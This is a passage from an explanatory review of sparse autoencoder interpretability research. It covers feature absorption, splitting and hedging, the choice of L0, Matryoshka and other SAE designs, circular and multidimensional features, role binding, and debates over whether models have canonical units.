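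A large enough dictionary can avoid this too. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, considers an L1 penalty with no limit on the number of features. If an activation uses two features with different directions, a single feature pointing straight at that activation can replace them with a smaller L1 penalty, because a straight line is shorter than a detour. The best dictionary can therefore have one feature for every direction in which the data lie. On artificial data shaped like a cross, a dictionary with 30 available features used only four, one for each arm.

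Dorrell's argument is a serious problem for the conjecture that an SAE of unlimited size would return the model's true features. Under the standard loss, such an SAE would return the directions of individual activations, which are true features only if each activation contains just one feature. However, the argument concerns an ideal solution, and real SAEs are far from that limit.

Composition is harder to establish in real models. Leask and colleagues found that a GPT-2 feature for Einstein breaks down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The SAE may have combined these directions into one feature because doing so reduces the sparsity penalty, but a model that stores facts about Einstein could also have a unit for him.

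### How "starts with S" falls silent on "snake"

Composition requires more SAE features than there are true ones, but feature absorption can occur when the SAE has the same number. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature (the child) is present only when another (the parent) is. For example, "snake" is a child of "starts with S" because every "snake" token starts with S.

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation is p + c for "snake" and p for any other S word. The correct dictionary has the directions p and c. Both features have the value 1 on "snake", so L0 and the L1 penalty are both 2.

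The following changes make the dictionary cheaper. The first feature keeps the direction p, but its encoder now takes the activation's value along p and subtracts its value along c:

- for other S words, 1 − 0 = 1, so the feature is active
- for "snake", 1 − 1 = 0, so the feature is silent

The direction of the second feature changes from c to (p + c)/√2. With an activation of √2, this feature reconstructs "snake" on its own. Both kinds of word are still reconstructed exactly, but on "snake" L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. If 5% of inputs are "snake" and 20% are other S words, the average L1 penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27. A researcher would see a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" but doesn't fire on "snake", with no obvious explanation.

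Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this error in *A is for Absorption* and proved that absorption lowers the loss. In their proof, the child's direction gradually takes on more of the parent's, while the parent's encoder subtracts more of the child. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout and the penalty steadily falls, so training can reach absorption by small steps. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer, which lowers the penalty for "snake" from 2 to 1. If its length is kept at 1, the penalty falls by less, but it still falls at every step.

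They also trained an SAE with four features on artificial activations made from four true features. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's features for that pair followed the pattern just described, and it still recovered the other two perfectly.

Absorption occurred even without a strict hierarchy. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's SAE feature was 1.00 on the parent alone but only 0.67 when both were present. Varying the parent's strength had a similar effect. The parent's SAE feature then stayed weakly active alongside the child, which corrected the amount of the parent's direction, but was inactive when the parent was weak. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

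### First letters in a language model

Looking for absorption in a real model requires a property with known correct answers, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation on the new word's token. They trained a probe on these activations for each letter, then compared the probes with features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

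For each letter, one or a few SAE features stood out as closely aligned with the probe, but no SAE matched the probes' accuracy. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter features that rarely fired on wrong tokens but missed many right ones. SAEs with a high L0 tended to show the opposite pattern.

One of the missing tokens was "short". In an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, a feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for variants of the word "short" activated instead. The cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's was only 0.12, about a fifth of that for the "starts with S" feature. But its activation on this token was about five times what the "starts with S" feature usually reached, so it added about as much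 of the probe's direction as that feature usually did.

Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. This second test shows that the "short" feature contained the information the model needed for spelling. It helps rule out uninteresting reasons why the S feature missed "short", such as a slightly high threshold.

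To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that a probe classified correctly but on which none of the SAE's features for that letter activated. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the spelling and had a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens as a fraction of all tokens the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, as the derivation suggests.

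The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they think the rate is an underestimate because it ignores partial absorption and cases with several absorbing features. They could not apply the measure beyond layer 17, by which point the model has already copied the letter to later tokens. First letters may also be especially prone to absorption, because a given word always has the same first letter. The experiment doesn't show how often features for deception or social bias would have similar gaps, though an unnoticed gap would do the most harm there.

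### Why broad features split

Feature splitting has a similar explanation. A small dictionary may have one feature for all punctuation marks, while a larger one can have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. If the larger dictionary also kept the general feature, every comma would activate two features. The sparsity penalty is lower if it drops the general feature and includes the punctuation direction in each specific one.

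Dorrell derives both errors, splitting and absorption, from a single condition. In a dictionary with the lowest possible loss, no feature is active only when another one is, so "Labrador" and "dog" cannot both be features in their ordinary senses. Splitting avoids this by replacing "dog" with a separate feature for each breed. Absorption can be seen as a form of splitting in which the "Labrador" feature absorbs the dog direction and a "dog" feature remains, but only for dogs whose breed has no feature of its own.

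Dorrell tested this condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among about 14 million pairs drawn from 3,700 sufficiently active features, none violated the condition on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code. On French text, a feature for French loanwords was active nearly everywhere, including every time a feature for words like "as" was active. The condition therefore does not hold automatically for every set of features.

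The absence of hierarchies among SAE features is therefore poor evidence that the model has none, since a standard SAE would remove them anyway. Dorrell draws the same conclusion about splitting. However, meeting the theory's condition does not guarantee an optimal dictionary, and the derivation ignores the restrictions of a real encoder.

Some splitting is harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for lowercase and uppercase L. A user can easily identify both and may want them separate. It is worse when the S feature fails to fire on "short", because a user can't tell from the feature itself that it has this gap.

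Changing the sparsity setting can also move a dictionary from specific features to general ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a family of concepts such as fruits, where each fruit's direction is a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own, whose squared length is α². If k fruits occur together, separate features rebuild them exactly at a penalty of λk, when λ is the price of each active feature. A single "fruit" feature costs λ but loses the individual parts, an error of α²k. The general feature is cheaper when

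λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three fruits and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with separate features and 2.0 with a single feature. At λ = 1, the losses are 3.0 and 2.5. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs on such artificial data, the switch between separate features and a single one came within one active feature of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also call this result absorption, but here the parent replaces its children, whereas in the "snake" case the child takes over from the parent.

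### When the dictionary is too small

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but a smaller dictionary causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with too few features to represent all the true ones mixes correlated true features together. They call this feature hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction error, not from the sparsity penalty.

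Suppose that an SAE has only one feature, and that a parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child on another 5%. If the SAE feature points exactly along the parent, it misses the child, which gives a squared error of 1 on 5% of inputs and an average of 0.05. Tilting the feature 13 degrees towards the child raises the error on inputs with the parent alone from 0 to 0.053, but lowers the error on inputs with both from 1 to 0.553. The average drops to 0.038. A small tilt reduces the average error because the increase on parent-only inputs grows with the square of the angle, while the decrease on inputs with both is roughly proportional to the angle.

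At the best angle, the child's share of the direction is about a quarter of the parent's. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with these frequencies and found the same proportion. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. When two features tended to occur together, the SAE mixed them unless the sparsity penalty was high enough. When they tended not to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount of the second, and a higher penalty did not help. The SAE did not mix features that were independent.

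To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature's direction had included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once a new feature represents the missing one. They compared the change in the old features with the change in an SAE trained further without new features, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It declined with size but did not reach zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

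In one example, a single added feature came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

Changing the dictionary's size therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Even the SAE with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many concepts represented in the model, so hedging may also affect very large dictionaries, though this study did not measure it at that size.

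### When L0 is wrong

Researchers also choose how many features may be active, a number called L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value. Researchers have usually treated it as a matter of preference, a trade-off between fewer active features and better reconstruction.

Their artificial data had 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correctly, but when the L0 was 5, every SAE feature was a mixture of true features. The researchers then built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, higher than the 2.73 of the trained SAE with the mixed features.

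The cause is again hedging. Because the SAE can activate only 5 features when 11 are present, each one reduces the reconstruction error by including a little of the features that tend to occur with it. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, the researchers initialised an SAE with the correct features and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from them. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

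This undermines the usual way of ranking SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lowest curve. At a low L0, a perfect dictionary would rank below a bad one.

No one knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it without labels. When SAE features are mixtures that share components, their directions are more similar, so the average similarity between directions should be lowest near the right L0. This was true in the artificial data. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks at about that L0.

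Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives target L0s of 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150, depending on the version, for Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection for the newer Gemma 3 models. The right value may differ for those models. Even within Gemma 2 2B, researchers in the 2024 study of first letters found the cleanest letter features at an L0 of 25–50 in earlier layers and 50–100 in later ones, though they warned against treating these figures as optimal.

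There may be no single right L0 for a whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that it was too high for some features and too low for others. They also say that their measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, because in one Gemma layer the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values.

An L0 that is too high can also severely reduce feature recovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 artificial features in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features per input but only 23.4% with 50.

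### Matryoshka SAEs and other repairs

Defenders of SAEs can reply that predictable errors can be corrected. The best-developed correction is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries of increasing size. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activation without the rest, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the errors at every level.

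In the "snake" example, suppose "starts with S" belongs to the inner dictionary and "snake" only to the outer one. If the S feature is active on "snake", the inner reconstruction misses only c, a squared error of 1. If the S feature is inactive, the inner reconstruction misses both p and c, a squared error of 2. Absorption still lets the full dictionary use one fewer active feature, but it now increases the inner reconstruction error.

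On first letters, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40 had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. They needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAEs. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on either name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for Lily and Sue, as well as a general feature for female words that still activated on both names.

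The drawbacks were modest. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Descriptions of its features predicted their activity about as well as descriptions of ordinary BatchTopK SAE features did. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the errors are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and not fundamental limits. Google has since adopted a Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2.

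These results refute the claim that absorption at its usual rate is inevitable. They also support the view that the objective shapes the features, because changing the loss while keeping the same model changed whether the dictionary had an intact feature for a first letter.

The correction also depends on the dictionary sizes that the researcher chooses in advance. An inner dictionary of six features is too small to represent all nine coloured shapes individually, but it can reconstruct each one from separate colour and shape features. If the inner dictionary has nine features, it can fit every combination, and training again favours features that combine colour and shape. The nested loss helps most when the level sizes suit the hierarchy in the model, but researchers train the SAE partly to discover that hierarchy.

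Other work has found remaining problems with Matryoshka SAEs. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), they reduce the "hard" form of absorption, in which a feature does not activate, but are still open to a "soft" form. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that Matryoshka SAEs did not fully recover one artificial hierarchy with correlations within and between levels. An SAE based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks features one at a time, recovered it fully. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that nesting does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

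OrtSAE tries to reduce absorption by penalising similarity between feature directions. *C²R* (2026) argues that absorption shows up in which features are active together, not in their directions, and penalises redundant activity instead. It also criticises Matryoshka SAEs for their poorer reconstruction, but a small loss of accuracy is a weak objection if the best reconstruction can come from the wrong features.

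Hedging is a more serious problem for nested dictionaries, because their inner levels are small dictionaries. In their 2025 study of hedging, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds some, so they gave each level an adjustable weight so that the two errors might cancel. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect features.

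They could recognise the right weight there because they knew the true features. For Gemma 2 2B, they had to rely on benchmarks, most of which use human-defined categories. On several of these, including classification and feature splitting, a Matryoshka SAE with each level's weight set to 0.75 times that of the next larger level did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. But the best weight differed between two benchmarks that should both measure the ability to remove one concept without disturbing others, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They also showed that a single weight cannot always cancel both errors for every feature at once.

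## The view that the real units are not single directions

Matryoshka SAEs and most of the other repairs still give every feature a single direction. Some researchers accept that a language model has real units but doubt that many of them have this form. One unit might be a plane containing the model's representations of the days of the week, and another might be a word combined with its role in a sentence. If so, an SAE with the right size and L0 could still miss them, because each of its features is a single direction.

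### Circles of days and months

The best-studied example is the circle of weekdays that Joshua Engels and colleagues found. A circle lies in a plane, and any plane can also be described by two separate directions, so the researchers needed a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a feature reducible if someone can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

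- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be for place names
- a and b form a mixture, in which b stays at zero on some of the inputs and only a varies, as when every breed of dog has its own direction

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates are not independent (on a circle of radius 1, a point with horizontal coordinate 1 must have vertical coordinate 0) and no straight line contains more than a negligible share of its points. Seven separate points, one for each day of the week, are harder to classify. A line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the inputs, and seven ordinary features would describe the points just as well. The researchers therefore measure reducibility by degree, and it matters whether the model ever uses the space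 between the days.

To search for such features, they grouped the directions in an SAE's dictionary by cosine similarity, reasoning that an SAE would represent one plane with many similar directions. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting points. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and the months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The researchers ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how irreducible they were, and the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

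An SAE found the circles, but the main evidence that models use them comes from the activations themselves. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but did no better than guessing, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

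The researchers then fitted a circle to the five directions in which the activations varied most. They moved the point for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, where activations do not normally lie, and Mistral's answer changed with the point's angle.

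The plane from the SAE worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point within that plane gave the new answer an average lead of 2.01 over the original in the model's next-token scores, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When the researchers used both unchanged at layer 6, the SAE's plane gave a lead of 2.32 and the fitted circle gave none. In this case, the individual SAE features were pieces of something larger, but as a group they were a good guide to what the model used.

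Seven separate features, one for each day, are a less natural description of phrases such as "very early on Monday", because in Mistral's layer 30 early Monday lay towards Sunday on the circle and late Monday towards Tuesday. A greater difficulty for this view is that the search found few other interpretable examples. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether their method had missed some, whether the remaining units have more than two dimensions, or whether few exist. The interventions also averaged out everything except the circle, so they show that the circle is enough to determine the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it alone.

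### How many directions a circle needs

Suppose a concept occupies a circle of radius 1 and an SAE may use only one feature for each point. If the nearest feature is at an angle θ from a point, the best reconstruction misses that point by sin θ. With N evenly spaced features, the worst-placed point is 180°/N from the nearest one, so the largest error is sin(180°/N). Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 features, below 5% takes 63 and below 1% takes 315. Each feature is active on one short arc, a pattern researchers call tiling.

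If two features can be active at once, four features that point right, up, left and down are enough to rebuild every point exactly. The SAE needs both left and right because feature values cannot be negative. But the values of the active features add up to 1.27 on average, compared with 1 for a single well-aimed feature. An L1 penalty therefore favours tiling, as it favours other kinds of splitting.

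Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the count to more dimensions. If a unit fills a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and at most k features may be active, with k less than d, then the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where ε is the largest error allowed and C does not depend on ε. With one active feature the exponent is d − 1, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the bound by 10 for a circle, by 100 for a sphere in three dimensions and by 100,000 in six dimensions. With two active features, the last figure falls to 100. Once k reaches d, d directions are enough. Dalili and Mahdavi let feature values be negative, so each direction also covers its opposite, and a 10% error on the circle takes 16 directions instead of 32.

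Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the small, exact dictionary is unstable under an L1 penalty. The penalty shrinks every active feature value by λ. A point halfway between two of the true directions then falls short by λ along both, for a combined error of λ√2. A new feature pointing at that point would fall short by only λ, so adding it lowers the loss. They argue that this repeats until the directions cover the sphere to a resolution of about λ/t, which takes on the order of (t/λ)^(d − 1) features.

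### Whether real SAEs fragment curved concepts

If tiling always lowered the loss this much, a few common concepts could use up a whole dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as dividing a fixed number of SAE features among the units in the data. When every unit is a single direction that is either present or absent, the best division gives one feature to each of the most common units, so a larger dictionary represents more units. But a curved unit can take up many features, each lowering the loss a little further.

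Suppose the i-th most common unit occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a unit represented by n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of units found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. If β is smaller, most additional features go into tiling, and the number of units found per SAE feature falls towards zero. In one simulation with a single curved unit, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million units.

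Whether adding features keeps reducing an SAE's loss depends on the exact shape. On points from hollow spheres with six or more dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the gains stopped at about 2d features, which corresponds to the four-feature solution for the circle. Real concepts seem to vary in this way. In GPT-2, the distance from the centre of the weekday circle reflects how strongly the concept is present, so the shape is closer to a cone. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the best argument that runaway tiling does not occur.

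The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi does not contradict this result, because it keeps the radius fixed and gives every input its best possible code. A real encoder is more limited, because it turns a feature on wherever the activation passes a threshold along one direction. With a threshold of 0.9, the feature is active within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and nowhere at radius 0.5, so it cannot pick out the same arc at every radius. This is a likely reason tiling stopped. If so, the result may not extend to TopK SAEs, which rank features against one another, because doubling an activation does not change that ranking if the encoder has no biases. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

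The researchers also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. Thousands of features on one low-dimensional shape would have almost identical directions, but they found few features with directions that close. In one SAE, some features did have a very close neighbour, but the neighbour never activated across more than 250 million tokens. They left open whether SAEs on real models have runaway tiling.

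In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a year, a temperature or a colour, and found that the activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces. They call these shapes manifolds, a term they describe as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They say an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of features can reconstruct every point on it, with no more features than the surrounding space has dimensions (two for a circle). An SAE shatters a manifold if different regions share almost no active features, and dilutes it if the active features overlap but no small group is enough to reconstruct the whole manifold.

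The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, including TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Averaged over concepts and SAE designs, adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past the number that would have been enough if the SAEs had captured it, so they concluded that the SAEs dilute manifolds. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

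Fragmentation is therefore real, but it looks moderate. In the GPT-2 SAE where the circles were found, the groups for days, months and years had 9, 16 and 10 features, rather than thousands. Some of these features may also be real units themselves, since the last digit of a year is an ordinary property of a written number.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways to find which features belong together. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues relied on, failed to separate the features for days, colours and temperatures. Records of which features tended to be active together, or tended not to be, did separate them, which may help explain why the earlier search found so little. One such method, using no labels, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked imprecision and measurement error in scientific text.

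To test whether Llama uses these shapes, the researchers gradually moved activations from one value of a concept to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This alone is weak evidence, because a small change in an activation usually causes a small change in the output whatever the geometry. The evidence is stronger when a position between two values has an intermediate meaning, as with early and late Monday on the circle.

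### Each design suits a particular shape

The same difficulty can arise with units that are not curved. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examined the region of activation space where an SAE feature can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from all others. A TopK SAE can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

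They tested both limits on artificial data. In one test, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs identified an outlying cluster with a perfect F1 score of 1, but their best score was 0.5 for a cluster near the centre that no straight line could separate from the rest. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when its k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

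Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". They built an alternative called SpaDE, in which each feature is active on activations near its own central point. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. Its features were also the best match for parts of speech in a small model trained on an artificial grammar, and for object classes in a vision model. But compact clusters are what SpaDE is good at finding. Its designers acknowledge that it assumes concepts lie apart from one another and that it may divide them too finely.

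Every richer design is open to the same objection, because an SAE built to return planes or family trees will return them. Evidence for a shape therefore has to come from outside any SAE built to return it. For planes and circles, the raw activations and the interventions on Mistral and Llama provide that evidence.

Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE around multidimensional units. Its dictionary consists of groups of directions, and it keeps the few groups that respond most strongly to an activation. The directions within an active group can be combined freely, so one group can represent a circle as well as a straight line. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. They prove that, for a single unit on its own, the loss is lowest when one group represents the whole unit. On GPT-2, with the same training data, this SAE had an absorption rate of 0.046, compared with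 0.114 for a TopK SAE, and descriptions of the two SAEs' features were about equally accurate.

One group of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons, for which the earlier SAE had used 35 features. Dalili and Mahdavi present this as a gain, and the group does preserve the order of the seasons, but it may combine several units. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, one group of six directions could represent all three colours and all three shapes, so a blue square would activate one group instead of two. The pressure to use few features, which leads an ordinary SAE to learn a "blue square" feature, could also make groups too broad. In GPT-2's own activations, it takes 14 of the 768 dimensions to capture 90% of the variation among these time concepts. That is few enough to support the idea of a low-dimensional unit, but more than the group's six directions can represent.

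### General concepts and their special cases

Matryoshka SAEs do not record which specific feature belongs to which general one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built that relation into the SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They started from a finding by Kiho Park and colleagues that a language model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The parts that distinguish different breeds lie together in a space with few dimensions.

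In the hierarchical SAE, each general feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 specific features. The small SAE runs only when the general feature is active, and it adds just one specific feature. Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical SAE on activations from Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE with the same number of general features, and its absorption rate rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. Its active features were also more similar across translations. When the researchers compared the eight most active features on the final token of the same sentence in English and French, the two sets differed by 8.4 features on average, out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

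Lower absorption is weak evidence that the model itself has hierarchies, because this SAE cannot activate a specific feature unless its general feature is active too. The better reconstruction comes partly from having many more features in total. The translation result is stronger evidence, because nothing in the design refers to languages.

Some of the hierarchies look natural, such as a feature for marriage with specific features for divorce and engagement. Others are mixed. A feature for airports had specific features for American airports, the word "airport" and the size of an airport, which are not three kinds of airport. Each general feature must have a list of alternatives from which the SAE picks one, so training will fill the list whether or not the language model has such alternatives. The geometry that Park and colleagues measured is better evidence for the hierarchy because it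 came from the language model's own representations, not from this SAE.

### Words and their roles

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words. If an activation were only the sum of a direction for each word, the two sentences would have the same activation. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that models bind each word (the filler) to its position in the sentence (the role) by multiplying their vectors. Every number in the filler's vector multiplies every number in the role's vector, and the activation is the sum over all the pairs:

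h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let "actor" be (1, 2), "chef" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). The actor as subject is then (1, 2, 0, 0), and the chef as object is (0, 0, 3, 1). If we leave out the verb, the first sentence is their sum, (1, 2, 3, 1), and the second sentence is (3, 1, 1, 2). Adding the word vectors without their roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

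An SAE can represent such activations with one feature for each pair of word and role. But the feature for the actor as subject, (1, 2, 0, 0), is at right angles to the one for the actor as object, (0, 0, 1, 2). Neither the list of features nor their cosine similarity would show that both involve an actor. On this view, the SAE's features are correct but incomplete, because each has an internal structure that the SAE leaves out.

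The researchers, Zhang Enyan and R. Thomas McCoy, fitted this formula to sentences with a fixed pattern, using 77 occupations as subjects or objects of five verbs. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the representations of three models designed to represent whole sentences, and more than 60% in three ordinary language models. They also used it to predict how an activation from a prompt about a linguist and a student would differ if the linguist were an actor. Editing the activation by the predicted difference changed the model's answer almost exactly as much as copying in the activation from a prompt about an actor and a student, with a correlation above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three language models.

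The edits show that these differences affect the output, but we would expect the same kind of difference if the features for word-role pairs were unrelated. An exploratory test gives better evidence for a shared structure. The researchers withheld some pairs when they fitted the formula, and it still worked on those pairs. This was possible only by combining information about the word from its other roles with information about the role from other words. The test bears on the central claim, but so far only for sentences whose roles the researchers labelled by hand.

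### Structure over time

An SAE processes each token's activation separately, but the meaning of a text builds up over many tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mismatch of statistical assumptions. The usual loss is a sum over tokens, and minimising it amounts to finding the most probable feature values, assuming that values at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution. Under that assumption, early and late tokens should need about the same number of features.

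In the two language models studied, by contrast, the number of dimensions needed to describe activations at a given position rose steadily through the text. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. Some of this would happen by chance, since 500 vectors can span 500 dimensions, but the activations showed much more structure than artificial data whose statistics stayed the same throughout the text. None of these measurements used an SAE, so they are independent evidence of structure over time.

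It is less clear how much harm the mismatch does. The loss doesn't reward continuity between tokens, but an SAE feature for a topic can still stay active through a long passage. A fixed number of active features is a more definite problem. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE reconstructs activations well with no more active features than the activations' local dimension, then some neighbouring activations must use different sets of features. A TopK SAE whose k suits the start of a text may therefore fragment the representation of later tokens if they need more dimensions.

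Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part predicted from the preceding tokens and a sparse part for what is new. Temporal SAEs, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe as a related design, favour features that change smoothly from token to token. Finding smooth features in an SAE trained to produce them is little evidence about the model. Lubana and colleagues' results are more specific. They report that the predictable part can be used to separate stories into events and to correctly parse garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure, while standard SAEs do poorly on both. However, their method can use all the preceding text, while an SAE processes one activation at a time, so some of the advantage may come from the additional information rather than from a closer match to the model's own units.

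## The view that no single decomposition is the right one

Defenders of the positions so far disagree about what units a language model has and whether an SAE finds them, but they all assume that there is a right answer. Pluralists doubt this, and think that a network can be divided into parts in several ways, each correct for some purpose. Pragmatists go further and judge a dictionary by what researchers can do with it. Both groups can accept that SAE features are informative, and even that many of them are real, but they reject the hope of finding a unique and complete set, which Leask and colleagues call canonical units.

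### The strong feature hypothesis

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) argues in detail against that hope. Smith was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, but the essay gives his personal view. Like Sharkey and colleagues after him, he accepts the weak linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong one, that all or nearly all features are single directions. He adds that much work on SAEs depends on a second assumption, that each direction has a meaning a person could understand in isolation. Either assumption could be true without the other, since a model might compute entirely with single directions that mean nothing to people, or might represent familiar concepts in a more complicated format. A long enough list of features would completely describe the model only if both assumptions hold.

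It is hard to say which simple concepts would be on such a list. "Dog" seems simple, but it can also be seen as a compound of all the breeds. "Greyhound" may be simple too, or it may be a variation on "dog", and it is unclear which of them a network should have a unit for. This is a good reason not to expect a model's features to match a list of concepts drawn up beforehand. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the model has definite units, because the difficulty concerns what the units represent, not the units themselves. Smith allows that a particular model could have one direction for "dog" however we analyse the concept.

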